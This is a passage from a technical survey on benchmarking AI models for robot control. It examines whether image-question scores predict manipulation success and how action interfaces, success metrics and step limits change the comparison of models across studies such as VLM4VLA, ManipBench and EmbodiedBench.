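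A test of closed-loop control needs changes during the task, such as a grasp that slips or a mug that moves after the robot has seen it. If someone moves the mug only before the robot starts, a policy could locate it in the first image and carry out the whole movement without looking again. MotorMind's trials met this condition when a person moved objects while the arm was working. A benchmark should also report how the policy responded to such changes, because the trained 7B model in ALFWorld overlooked nearly every failed action and still solved most of the games.

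A score may fall after a disturbance because the policy doesn't use the relevant information, or because it uses that information but has never practised that situation. If a copy of the policy still fails after training on similar disturbances, lack of practice becomes a less likely explanation.

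## Whether image-question scores predict robot control

Image questions cost so much less than rollouts that even a rough forecast from them would save robot developers a lot of work. The argument for relying on such a forecast goes like this:

- Image-question scores measure how well a model perceives a scene and reasons about it.
- Controlling a robot requires perception and reasoning.
- Therefore, a model with higher question scores will control a robot better.

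The argument that image-question scores predict robot control needs a further assumption, that models differ in control mainly because they differ in perception and reasoning. Every driver needs to see the road, for example, but beyond a certain standard, sharper eyesight doesn't make a better driver. If developers train the model on robot data before it acts, it also has to retain the abilities behind its question scores. And models can answer many image questions without the images, so each benchmark needs checking to see whether its scores measure perception.

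### Nine VLMs, one recipe

*VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the conclusion directly. It used the same method to turn nine vision-language models into vision-language-action models, then compared their results with the original models' question scores.

The recipe adds one new token to the model's input, after the image and the instruction. A small network converts the model's internal representation of that token into the next few movements of the arm. These additions make up less than 1% of the parameters, so differences between the policies should come mainly from the VLMs. Zhang and colleagues trained the whole model to reproduce the movements in recorded demonstrations. Each policy received a single camera image but no reading of the arm's position, which it might have used as a shortcut.

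Each policy was trained and tested separately on three benchmarks. On CALVIN, the policies learned in three versions of the desk scene and were then tested in a fourth with different colours. The score is the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five. On SIMPLER, they learned from recordings of a real robot and attempted four simulated tasks. On LIBERO, they attempted its ten long tasks. The SIMPLER and LIBERO columns show success rates in percent.

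| VLM | Parameters (billions) | CALVIN (out of 5) | SIMPLER | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3VL-30B-A3B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.06 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 4.4 | 3.94 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 3.8 | 3.86 | 48.0 | 43.0 |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9 | 3.51 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| PaliGemma-2 | 3.0 | 3.41 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
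| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |

Question scores had a correlation of 0.84 with results on CALVIN, −0.36 on SIMPLER and −0.19 on LIBERO, so models that answered questions better tended to do slightly worse on the last two. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on CALVIN and first on SIMPLER, and the two smallest models had the highest success rates on LIBERO.

Kosmos-2's lead on SIMPLER depends on one task, stacking one cube on another, which it completed in 29.2% of attempts. No other model in the table exceeded 4.2%. Kosmos-2 would rank fifth on the average of the other three tasks, which involve moving a carrot, an eggplant and a spoon. SIMPLER's 96 trials per model are also too few to reliably rank models whose scores differ by a few points.

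The strong correlation on CALVIN also needs caution, because it comes largely from the gap between the six Qwen models, which all completed at least 3.86 tasks, and the other three, which completed at most 3.51. Within the Qwen group, the smallest model did best. For the Qwen models, Zhang and colleagues averaged published scores on 18 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and of reading text in images. PaliGemma and Kosmos-2 are not general-purpose models and lack most of these scores, so Zhang and colleagues estimated their general ability from a few specialised tests and adjusted the results downward. The positions of the three models that matter most to the correlation therefore depend partly on judgement.

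The same nine models rank in roughly opposite orders on CALVIN and SIMPLER, with a rank correlation of about −0.65 (calculated from the table), so no single question score could have predicted both well. Robot control is therefore not a single ability, and a question set may predict results on one benchmark but not the other.

The SIMPLER result also comes from only nine models. With so few, a measured correlation of −0.36 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.83 to 0.40, so the result is good evidence against a strong positive relationship but doesn't rule out a weak one.

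### Training a model to answer better

A correlation across models can't show whether better question answering causes better control, because the models differ in many other ways. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing this by training the same VLM on additional data before turning it into a VLA. Most of the data was questions about robots or physical space, which should be more relevant to control than general image questions.

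Four of these experiments trained Qwen2.5VL-3B on image questions. One dataset contained tasks in which the model had to point to locations, another had questions about sizes and distances in rooms, and a third had questions about spatial relations in robot images. The fourth, built from 176,000 real robot recordings, included questions such as which coloured arrow shows the direction the robot will move next. Training improved the model's scores by about 20% on pointing, 15% on the spatial benchmark VSI-Bench and 60% on the test questions from the robot recordings.

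None of the retraining improved results on CALVIN. The original model completed an average of 3.86 tasks, and the four retrained versions completed between 3.76 and 3.85. The larger Qwen2.5VL-7B completed 4.06, compared with 3.89 for RoboBrain2, a model developed from it as a general "robot brain". Training that also included generating depth maps and other images lowered the larger model's score to 3.88, while a mixture of embodied and general questions lowered it the least, to 3.98.

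The drops are small, so the safest reading is that the extra training made little difference. But a benefit should have been easiest to find on CALVIN, the one benchmark where question scores correlated with control. That correlation probably reflects other differences between the model families.

Part of this evidence may deserve less weight, because some of the training may have taught the model only patterns in the questions, as in Brown and colleagues' experiment with VSI-Bench. Learning those patterns would not improve control. This objection is less convincing for pointing, where the model has to give coordinates in a particular image.

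### Pretraining helps, but the visual features have to change

A robot may still benefit from a VLM despite these results. Zhang and colleagues also trained three of the models with the same architecture but random starting values instead of the VLM's learned ones. In a separate experiment, they started with the VLM's learned values but froze its vision encoder, the part that turns the image into features, so that robot training could change only the rest of the model.

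| VLM | Benchmark | Everything trained | Vision encoder frozen | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | SIMPLER (%) | 48.0 | 24.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | SIMPLER (%) | 46.8 | 25.5 | 18.2 |
| PaliGemma-1 | SIMPLER (%) | 55.3 | 13.3 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | CALVIN (out of 5) | 3.86 | 2.86 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | CALVIN (out of 5) | 4.06 | 2.82 | 1.77 |
| PaliGemma-1 | CALVIN (out of 5) | 3.51 | 0.50 | 1.13 |

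Performance collapsed without pretraining, which supports the premise that control draws on what a VLM has learned. But freezing the vision encoder cut the Qwen models' success on SIMPLER by about half and PaliGemma's by about three quarters, leaving PaliGemma worse off than with no pretraining. Freezing the word embeddings, which represent the words of the instruction, made little difference.

One explanation is that VLMs learn mostly from photographs and few simulated scenes. Zhang and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain the effect of freezing, because it still reduced performance severely on SIMPLER, where the robot training used real images. They propose that answering questions and controlling an arm require different visual information. Answering that a mug is on the counter requires the type of object and its rough position. Grasping the mug by its handle also requires the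 handle's angle and its distance from the gripper, to within about a centimetre.

An experiment with Qwen3VL-4B tested this idea by adding a step before the usual robot training. In this step, the VLM learned to predict the arm's movements in real recordings, with the movements written as tokens in the answer to a question. The vision encoder was then frozen while the VLA was trained. Success on SIMPLER was 27.6% without the extra step, 28.0% when the step had changed only the language part of the model, and 45.7% when it had also changed the vision encoder.

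The experiment shows that the encoder's features were a bottleneck and that training on movements can improve them. The encoder saw many robot images during the extra step, so the experiment does not fully settle whether its features had lacked necessary visual information or it had just been unfamiliar with such images. The recordings also came from the same dataset as the later robot training, so the encoder had already learned from the relevant demonstrations before it was frozen. When Zhang and colleagues left the encoder free to change throughout, the extra step raised success only from 56.3% to 59.4%.

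A VLA can also understand what to do and still fail to do it. In *From Intention to Execution* (2025), Irving Fang and colleagues tested VLAs on 50 simulated tasks and found that, in unfamiliar conditions, the policies often showed the right intention but failed to carry out the movement. They also found that training on robot actions can erode the original VLM's reasoning ability, so the abilities a question score measures may not remain when the robot acts.

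### A score based on movement

If image questions measure the wrong thing, a different test might predict robot control better. In *Sensorimotor Alignment*, Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) proposed one that needs no rollouts and no robot training. It is based on the idea that a model suited to control should represent two situations as similar when they call for similar movements. A mug and a jar at the same spot on the counter look different, but reaching for either takes much the same motion.

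To calculate the score, Xie and colleagues took 6,000 recordings of a robot arm. From each one, they gave the model a single image and the instruction, and averaged its internal features into one list of numbers. For each recording i, they found the k recordings with the most similar features, F(i), and the k recordings in which the arm moved most similarly just after the image, M(i). The comparison of movements allows for differences in speed. In its simplest form, the score is the average overlap between the two sets:

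m = (1/Nk) × Σ |F(i) ∩ M(i)|,

where N is the number of recordings and k is 10. If three of the ten recordings in one set also appear in the other, the overlap for that recording is 0.3. The published scores use a weighted and normalised version of this overlap.

Xie and colleagues calculated the score for eight of the nine VLMs in *VLM4VLA*, leaving out the largest, and compared it with the models' success rates on SIMPLER after robot training. The score's correlation with success rate was 0.681, while the correlation for image-question scores was −0.154.

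Each correlation rests on only eight points, so the contrast between them is less certain than it looks. The 95% interval is about −0.05 to 0.94 for 0.681 and about −0.77 to 0.62 for −0.154. These intervals overlap from about −0.05 to 0.62, so the data do not establish that the new measure predicts success better than questions do.

The result also depends on how much of the arm's movement the score covers. The correlation of 0.681 comes from comparing three time steps, and it falls to about 0.38 with the values that Xie and colleagues list for seven. The correlation also varied for five policies on physical robots, where it was 0.83 with a length of movement chosen after exploring the data but 0.43 with the length specified in advance.

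The evidence is stronger for 12 finished VLAs. The score's correlation with their success on SIMPLER was about 0.7 and stayed above 0.6 for every length of movement tested on the main dataset. But a developer with finished VLAs has already done the robot training. Xie and colleagues acknowledge testing few models in each comparison and recommend the score only for deciding which models to try first.

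### Questions that do predict success

The best evidence that question scores predict robot control comes from *ManipBench* (Zhao, Raval and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 12,617 multiple-choice questions about how a robot should move. In a typical question, the image has labelled points on the objects and a grid over the scene, and the model chooses where the gripper should grasp and where it should go next. Many of the questions come from recordings of real robots, and 2,662 are about handling fabric.

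Zhao and colleagues then let eight of the VLMs direct a physical arm in seven tasks, such as putting an apple in the box that fits it best or moving a cloth while keeping it flat. Each model had 21 trials. The best, Gemini-2.5-pro, succeeded in 18 and the worst, GLM-4V-9B, in 2.

Across the eight models, the correlation between accuracy on all the questions and physical success was 0.889. For the fabric questions alone it was 0.950, though the success rate covered all seven tasks, three of which involved no fabric. One model's reported total is 8 successes, but its results on the separate tasks add up to 11. Using 11 lowers the fabric correlation to about 0.92. Even with eight models, the 95% interval for 0.950 runs from about 0.74 to 0.99, which supports a strong relationship.

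However, the physical trials were much like another set of questions. The model saw an image with marked points and a grid, then chose a point to grasp and a square to move to. The robot's software guided the gripper. *ManipBench* therefore shows that a model that answers such questions well also makes good choices when a robot carries them out, which is useful to developers who plan to use a VLM this way. It provides little evidence about whether the model could control the movement itself.

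The questions may also partly test general ability. The eight models ranged from a small open model to the strongest commercial ones of early 2025, and models this varied will often rank similarly on very different tests. Accuracy on the common-sense questions about fabric, such as which of four actions would probably not produce a fold, had a correlation of 0.92 with physical success. The correlation was 0.66 for questions about which grid square contains a marked point, which seem closer to what the robot trials required. With eight models, the difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that the questions most like the robot trials predict success best.

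In *Static and Plugged*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a broader case for testing without interaction. They argue that most tasks depend on a few decisive moments, such as identifying the right object or grasping it at the right place, and that the path between those moments usually matters little. Their benchmark, StaticEmbodiedBench, therefore tests models on selected images from recorded tasks. They estimate that a sample takes about 0.1 seconds, compared with about 10 seconds per task in a simulator or on a robot, and that preparation takes minutes instead of days or weeks.

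The benchmark asks VLMs 1,000 questions about planning, perception and the next step in a task already under way. The best models scored almost 89% on planning but only 53% on choosing the next step. A static test can therefore detect that models do worse in the middle of a task than at the beginning. But its recorded images leave out most of the situations a model's own mistakes would create.

StaticEmbodiedBench scores VLAs by comparing their predicted movements with those of a human operator. Xiao and colleagues checked these scores by running one policy, Octo, on a physical arm in 50 tasks. The average correlation between its static scores and its physical results was 0.66. This is evidence that the scores can identify which tasks Octo will do poorly on, but because the check included only one policy, it does not show that they can identify the better of two.

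There is some reason to doubt that image-question scores predict robot control. OpenVLA scored 46.7 points on StaticEmbodiedBench and a version of π0 scored 19.8, but in *VLM4VLA*'s comparison on SIMPLER, OpenVLA succeeded in 4.2% of trials and π0 in 60.4%. The two studies used differently trained versions of π0, so the results do not directly contradict each other. For image questions, Xiao and colleagues say that the gap between static and interactive results can often be negligible, but they did not measure it.

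### Ten frontier models without robot training

The models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for ten newer models. Its Embodied Agent Arena combines 1,000 cases from 32 existing benchmarks and a new set of geometry questions. The models receive no robot training and act through each benchmark's own interface, often by writing short programs.

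The table lists four of the results. The spatial questions cover topics such as relative distances and how a scene looks from another viewpoint. In 70 further cases, the model outlines the part of an object to use for an action, such as the cutting part of a tool. The score is the overlap between the outline and the correct region, from 0 to 1. The planning tasks include household chores, navigation and simulated science experiments, and the manipulation tasks require control of an arm or gripper.

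| Model | Spatial questions (%) | Outlining the part to use | Planning tasks (%) | Manipulation tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6 | 0.441 | 70.1 | 44.0 |
| Astra | 69.4 | 0.379 | 80.3 | 41.8 |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9 | 0.307 | 36.9 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5 | 0.397 | 48.4 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.4 | 0.291 | 48.4 | 18.7 |
| Fable | 62.0 | 0.328 | 63.7 | 24.7 |
| Sol | 60.7 | 0.325 | 44.6 | 19.8 |
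| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 51.6 | 0.249 | 31.2 | 20.9 |
| Qwen-397B | 50.6 | 0.092 | 19.1 | 9.9 |
| Qwen-27B | 48.0 | 0.051 | 19.1 | 11.0 |

The models' ranking on spatial questions is a fair guide to their ranking on planning tasks, with a rank correlation of about 0.82, but the correlation with manipulation is about 0.50. Qwen-Max accounts for much of the difference, since it came third on the questions and last on manipulation. Without it, the correlation with manipulation rises to about 0.82.

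Some of Qwen-Max's failures came from faulty code rather than a poor understanding of the physical world. On the CALVIN tasks, its programs contained syntax errors in 95 of 200 rounds, so the robot could not carry them out. CALVIN supplied only ten of the 182 manipulation tasks, and syntax errors may not explain the rest of Qwen-Max's low score. But they show that a model can score poorly on a robot test because of problems that would not show up in its answers to spatial questions.

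Most of the agreement between question scores and action scores comes from the gap between the three open models at the bottom of the table and the seven commercial ones. Among the commercial models alone, the rank correlation between spatial-question scores and manipulation scores is only about 0.36. Astra and Qwen-Max scored half a point apart on the questions, but Astra completed more than twice as many planning tasks and more than four times as many manipulation tasks.

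Some questions are also too easy to distinguish the models. All ten scored at least 80% when asked which object was to the left or right in an image, and at least 90% when asked which was nearer to the camera. A robot may need these abilities, but they can't explain why one of these models controls it better than another.

Huang and colleagues give examples of what can go wrong between making the right decision and finishing the task. In a sphere-placing task, DeepSeek brought the gripper within 2.8 millimetres of the position it had requested above the sphere. But four later checks showed that the gripper was not holding the sphere, which had moved. On CALVIN, 65 of the 100 attempts by the ten models included at least one program error. In 62 of those 65, the model later produced a program that ran, but only three of these attempts completed the whole sequence.

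### Distance from action, or fine-tuning?

Two differences between the studies might explain why question scores predict success in only some of them. One is how closely the questions resemble the decisions the robot has to make. The other is fine-tuning, the additional training on robot data that turns a VLM into a VLA.

| Test of control | Questions | Model retrained for control? | Correlation |
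|---|---|---|---|
| Seven physical tasks (*ManipBench*) | Where to grasp and move | No | 0.89 |
| Planning (Embodied Agent Arena) | Spatial relations | No | 0.82 (rank) |
| Manipulation (Embodied Agent Arena) | Part of the object to use | No | 0.81 (rank) |
| Manipulation (Embodied Agent Arena) | Spatial relations | No | 0.50 (rank) |
| CALVIN (*VLM4VLA*) | General | Yes | 0.84 |
| LIBERO (*VLM4VLA*) | General | Yes | −0.19 |
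| SIMPLER (*VLM4VLA*) | General | Yes | −0.36 |

The Embodied Agent Arena offers the best evidence that image questions predict robot control better when they resemble the control task more closely, because it compares different questions for the same models on the same tasks. Outlining the part of an object to use is closer to manipulation than judging spatial relations is, and scores on it better predicted how the models ranked on manipulation tasks (0.81 against 0.50). With ten models, that difference is suggestive at most.

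But the distance between the questions and the robot's decisions can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues used several extra training datasets about pointing, spatial relations in robot scenes or the robot's next movement, and none of these improved control on CALVIN. If similarity to the robot's decisions were enough, those questions should have helped more than general ones.

Fine-tuning would explain that result. In *ManipBench* and the Embodied Agent Arena, the same model answers the questions and makes the robot's decisions, so any ability that helps with one can help with the other. In *VLM4VLA*, robot training changes every part of the model after the question scores have been recorded. How well the resulting policies perform may depend more on how readily the visual features adapt than on how useful they were for answering questions. The freezing experiments support this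 explanation, as does Xie and colleagues' finding that, among finished VLAs, success correlates with how well the image features match the arm's movements, and much less with the features of the instruction.

CALVIN is the exception. Its policies were fine-tuned too, but the correlation was still 0.84, probably because the gap between model families was wide. *ManipBench* and the Embodied Agent Arena also included models of very different strength, which alone would raise their correlations. Question scores seem to separate strong models from weak ones but are much less reliable for choosing between models of similar strength, which is the choice developers usually face.

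To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test the same VLMs before and after robot training. They could give each VLM both general questions and questions about where to grasp, have it direct a robot without further training, then turn it into a VLA and repeat the tasks. If scores on the grasping questions predicted success before the robot training but not after it, fine-tuning would be the main cause. If they predicted success both times and scores on the general questions did not predict it either time, the cause would be the distance between the general questions and the robot's tasks.

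## Comparing models tested through different interfaces

Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 64.0% of the household tasks in one benchmark and 19.7% of the pick-and-place tasks in another. Both benchmarks use the simulator behind ALFRED and stop each attempt after 30 steps. In the first, the model could give the command "find an apple" and the robot would go to the apple in one step. In the second, the model had to specify every turn in degrees and every movement in metres. The tasks also differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of the commands alone. A success rate depends on the interface as well as the model, so rates from different tests seldom show which model is better.

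### What the interface provides

A policy that issues high-level commands can complete the mug request in about six steps, while one that moves a gripper a few centimetres at a time may need hundreds. A limit of 30 steps leaves the first policy plenty of room for mistakes but makes the task impossible for the second.

Tests also differ in the information they give the model. Researchers call information privileged if it comes from the simulator's internal records and a robot in a real home could not obtain it. The exact position of every object is one example. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard*, which ranks entries in a competition on simulated household tasks, has separate standard and privileged tracks for this reason. Most published scores are not labeled this way. Robostral Navigate, a policy trained for navigation, has a published success rate of about 77% on a widely used route-following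 test. According to *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the policy chose points to walk to, and the simulator's path planner moved the robot between them.

The models also differ in training, since developers usually train a VLA on demonstrations from the simulator in which they test it, while a general-purpose model may never have seen that simulator. Tests with new instructions reduce the VLA's advantage but don't remove it. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with simulated and physical robots, has eight tasks whose instructions are new to the policy, but the training data include the skills they require. General-purpose models may also have had relevant training. Zhou and colleagues could not verify whether the commercial models they tested had been trained on the same benchmarks.

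Some tests let the model practise first. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model gets five practice episodes per task and keeps the notes and code it wrote. GPT-6 Astra also had notes from earlier exploration when it nearly solved LIBERO-PRO, while the specialised policy π0.5 had no such notes.

Models may also be given different amounts of memory within a rollout, such as only the current image with a written history, the last 20 turns, or everything since the start. Any limit on steps, model calls, time or money also affects the score, because a model with a higher limit can make more attempts to correct its mistakes.

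### What counts as success

The same behaviour can produce very different success rates depending on how a benchmark defines success. Zhou and colleagues asked a volunteer to find named objects in 100 episodes of a navigation benchmark, using the same camera view and commands as the models. A stop counted as a success only if it was within a set distance of a viewing position marked by the benchmark's annotators. The volunteer succeeded in 43% of episodes when that distance was 0.1 metres, 79% at 0.25 metres and 85% at 1 metre. The rate rose to 97% when the researchers also accepted stops where the object had been visible in the last few images.

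Models can lose points because of gaps in the annotations. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped in front of a television that the annotators had missed, and the benchmark counted this as a failure because the nearest approved position was 18 metres away.

A success rate also gives no credit for partly finished tasks. A progress score does. Like ALFRED's partial credit, it is usually the average share of goal conditions met:

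progress = (1/N) × Σ mᵢ/Mᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the number of conditions in rollout i and mᵢ is the number the policy met. Progress scores are useful when tasks are so hard that nearly every policy fails, but they can change the ranking. On BEHAVIOR's public validation tasks, the Comet team completed 14.4% of tasks and the Robot Learning Collective 11.2%. On the competition's partial-credit score, the Collective led by 26.1% to 18.3%. RoboColiseum's scores include partial credit too, so they should not be compared with success rates from other platforms.

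Navigation researchers often report success weighted by path length (SPL), which has the same form as ALFRED's efficiency score but uses distances in place of action counts:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × lᵢ/max(pᵢ, lᵢ).

Sᵢ is 1 if rollout i succeeds and 0 if it fails, lᵢ is the length of the shortest route to the goal, and pᵢ is the distance the robot travelled. Suppose a robot reaches the goal by the shortest route in one rollout, reaches it in another after travelling 10 metres when the shortest route was 8 metres, and fails in a third. Its success rate is 67% and its SPL is (1 + 0.8 + 0)/3, or 60%.

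SPL is hard to interpret without the success rate. A policy that always succeeds but takes routes twice as long as necessary scores 50%, and so does one that takes the shortest route when it succeeds but fails half the time. SPL also ignores turning on the spot, the time the model takes to choose actions, and the cost of running it.

### EmbodiedBench: the same models at two levels of action

EmbodiedBench, which Yang and colleagues released in February 2025, tested 19 general-purpose models with both high-level and low-level actions. Its 1,128 tasks span four environments. In EB-ALFRED, the model chooses from 171 to 298 commands, depending on the objects in the scene, and can send the robot straight to any object. EB-Habitat has 70 commands and lets the robot go only to furniture and other places that hold objects, so the robot may have to check several places to find an object. In EB-Navigation,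 the model moves the robot and turns its camera in small steps. In EB-Manipulation, the model controls an arm with seven numbers per action.

The table shows success rates in percent for the two leading models and for GPT-4o without images. These results are outdated, but the pattern is still relevant.

| Environment | Tasks | Step limit | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
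| EB-ALFRED (high-level) | 300 | 30 | 64.0 | 56.3 | 58.0 |
| EB-Habitat (high-level) | 300 | 30 | 68.0 | 59.0 | 56.0 |
| EB-Navigation (low-level) | 300 | 20 | 44.7 | 57.7 | 17.4 |
| EB-Manipulation (low-level) | 228 | 15 | 25.4 | 28.9 | 16.2 |

Claude led with high-level actions and GPT-4o with low-level ones, so which model came out ahead depended on the kind of action tested. The evidence is clearest for EB-Navigation, where GPT-4o's lead of 13 points is about three times its standard error. In EB-Manipulation, GPT-4o completed only eight more tasks than Claude, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

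The last column shows how much the interface helped. GPT-4o completed 174 of the 300 EB-ALFRED tasks without images and 169 with them. That difference is too small to suggest that images did harm, but they clearly contributed little. The robot could find any object by name, the simulator reported in words whether each action had worked, and the prompt contained ten worked examples. On the 50 basic EB-ALFRED tasks, removing the feedback lowered success by 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and 8 for Claude. Removing the examples lowered success to around 40% for both models, from 64% for GPT-4o and 72% for Claude.

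Images were more useful when the robot had to search. Without them, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 64% to 36% on EB-Habitat's 50 longest tasks and from 55% to zero on EB-Navigation's long tasks. Its average over all EB-Habitat tasks hardly changed.

The low-level tests also include aids for the model. EB-Manipulation divides the arm's workspace into a grid, draws numbered boxes around objects and gives the model their estimated positions. Those positions may explain how GPT-4o completed 16.2% of the tasks without any images. When Yang and colleagues removed the boxes, GPT-4o's success on the 48 basic tasks fell from 39.6% to 27.1%, or six fewer tasks, and Claude's fell from 37.5% to 29.2%, or four fewer.

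The kinds of mistakes also depended on the level of action. In a sample of GPT-4o's failures, Yang and colleagues attributed 4% to perception in EB-ALFRED and 33% in EB-Manipulation. The high-level commands in EB-ALFRED left few situations where misreading an image would matter.

### Movement commands and separate skills

*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the second benchmark from the start of this section. It is called NativeEmbodied because the model has to use basic movement commands and choose the numbers itself, for example "move ahead 0.8 metres" or "rotate left 30 degrees". The model receives the instruction, the camera images and a record of its actions. The 1,085 test cases include three kinds of complete task. In exploration, the model looks around a room to answer a question. In search, it has to approach an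 object and place a crosshair on it. In interaction, it has to put an object in a given place. Picking up, placing, opening and closing are still ready-made commands, so even this interface doesn't test grasping.

Four further tests separately measure the skills these tasks combine. In the perception test, the model must list the visible objects and their locations. In the alignment test, it must turn the camera to centre an object already in view, and in the navigation test, it must move to within a metre of a visible object. In the planning test, the model uses ready-made navigation commands instead of the basic movements. The table shows six of the 15 models. The figures are percentages of tasks completed or questions answered correctly, except for perception, where they are F1 scores, which account for both missed and wrongly reported objects.

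| Model | Exploration | Search | Interaction | Perception | Alignment | Navigation | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52.4 | 34.6 | 38.3 | 84.0 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 72.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 40.8 | 14.4 | 33.7 | 80.5 | 45.1 | 41.7 | 68.4 |
| Claude-4-opus | 37.9 | 4.6 | 36.3 | 79.6 | 39.3 | 53.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 36.9 | 0.7 | 22.3 | 74.3 | 7.5 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 33.0 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 76.4 | 12.7 | 61.1 | 37.8 |
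| Claude-3.5-sonnet | 31.1 | 3.3 | 19.7 | 73.8 | 9.8 | 47.9 | 55.4 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were much better at describing what they saw than at centring the camera on it. Their perception scores were only about ten points below o3's, but o3's alignment score was more than six times theirs. Qwen2.5-VL-72B ranked second of the 15 models in navigation but completed few interaction tasks, probably because it planned poorly.

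Peng and colleagues then tested which weak skills were holding back Claude 3.5 Sonnet by supplying them one at a time. A written description of each image, taken from the simulator's records, made little difference. A command that pointed the camera at any visible object greatly improved search. Letting the robot jump to visible objects improved all three tasks, and dividing the task into subtasks in advance improved exploration and interaction. Each of these aids resembles a standard feature of another benchmark. For example, EB-ALFRED's "find" command handles both navigation and search.

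Asking Gemini-2.5-pro and Claude-4-opus to reason before each action improved their perception and planning but worsened their alignment and navigation. A prompt can therefore change a model's score on one test relative to another if the tests stress different skills.

The study also shows that averaging steps over successful searches alone can mislead. In those searches, Claude-4-opus averaged 6.9 steps and o3 averaged 15.6, but Claude succeeded in only 4.6% of its searches, perhaps the easiest ones. Peng and colleagues therefore also report an average over all searches, counting each failure as one step more than the limit. By that measure, o3 averaged 25.7 steps and Claude 29.8.

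### Fourteen models with one minimal interface

The fairest way to compare models is to give them all the same interface. Zhou and colleagues tested 14 general-purpose models this way, giving each only two tools. One returns the view from the robot's forward camera. The other carries out a list of moves: forward 0.25 metres, turn 15 degrees left or right, or stop. The model receives no map, depth readings or position, and the movement tool does not report collisions. Each run starts with no memory of earlier ones and allows up to 500 moves.

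The main test, R2R-CE, gives the model written directions through a building, such as which door to take and where to wait. The robot must stop within 3 metres of the end of the route. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 83.0% of 100 episodes and Claude Opus 5.5 in 82.3%, both averages of three runs. GPT-6 Astra averaged 75.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna came last with 38.0%. One human tester scored 94%. On RxR-CE, a similar test, Astra scored 89% and the tester 83%. With only one tester and 100 episodes, a six-point gap does not show that Astra is better than people in general.

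Zhou and colleagues also changed the interface while keeping the models and episodes the same. In one version, a trained program proposed places to walk to, called waypoints, and the model had to choose one. In another, the model could use either waypoints or basic moves. A third version added a program that estimates the robot's position and builds a map. They also ran SmartWay and O2C-Nav, two older navigation systems that call the model at fixed points in a procedure designed by people. The table gives success rates on R2R-CE in percent, and a dash means no result.

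| Model | Basic moves | Waypoints only | Either | Either, plus map | SmartWay | O2C-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 81 | 83 | 86 | 62 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3 | 83.7 | 85.7 | 88.0 | 65 | 69 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.7 | – | – | – | 59 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.7 | 70 | 78 | 80 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68.3 | 69 | 77 | 78 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.0 | 59 | 51 | 56 | – | – |
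| GPT-5.5 | 46.0 | 67 | – | – | 49 | 54 |

Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 22 points with basic moves but by only 2 with waypoints, because GPT-5.5 improved a lot and Fable 5 hardly at all. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, rose from 5% to 43%. Providing waypoints removes some of the work that weaker models can't do, which narrows the differences between models' scores.

The fixed procedures had a similar effect, raising GPT-5.5's score slightly but lowering Fable 5.1's by about 21 points. Fable 5.1 had the highest score with basic moves but finished behind Astra and Opus 5.5 in O2C-Nav. The control program around the model mattered less. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the developers' own agent software with a simple open-source loop, scores rose or fell by at most about eight points, and by less than four for the three strongest models.

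Success rates alone don't show the large differences in effort between interfaces. The next table compares the five interfaces for Opus 5.5, with model calls, time and cost relative to basic moves.

| Interface | Success (%) | SPL (%) | Model calls | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic moves | 82.3 | 71.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Waypoints only | 83.7 | 71.1 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Either | 85.7 | 75.3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
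| Basic moves, plus map | 82.7 | 69.9 | 0.74 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| Either, plus map | 88.0 | 75.4 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.05 |

With basic moves, a typical Opus 5.5 episode took 25 calls and 66 seconds, and cost $0.14. Its predecessor, Opus 5, needed 41 calls, 3.8 minutes and $0.70, and its success rate was 12 points lower. A limit of two minutes or 50 cents per episode would make that gap much larger.

A shared interface can still suit some models better than others, and it can itself cause failures. The move tool reports that a step forward was carried out even when a wall or a sofa blocked it. In one run, Opus 5.5 failed 18 of the 100 episodes, and in ten of those the robot had pushed against an obstacle that the tool did not report. Zhou and colleagues consider this the direct cause of two failures, including one in which the robot stood in a doorway for more than 100 steps. More often, the model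 chose the wrong door or object early on and did not go back, which a collision report would not have prevented. A separate Claude Opus 5.5 session made these diagnoses from the logs and images, and no person checked them independently.

### How many rollouts it takes to rank two models

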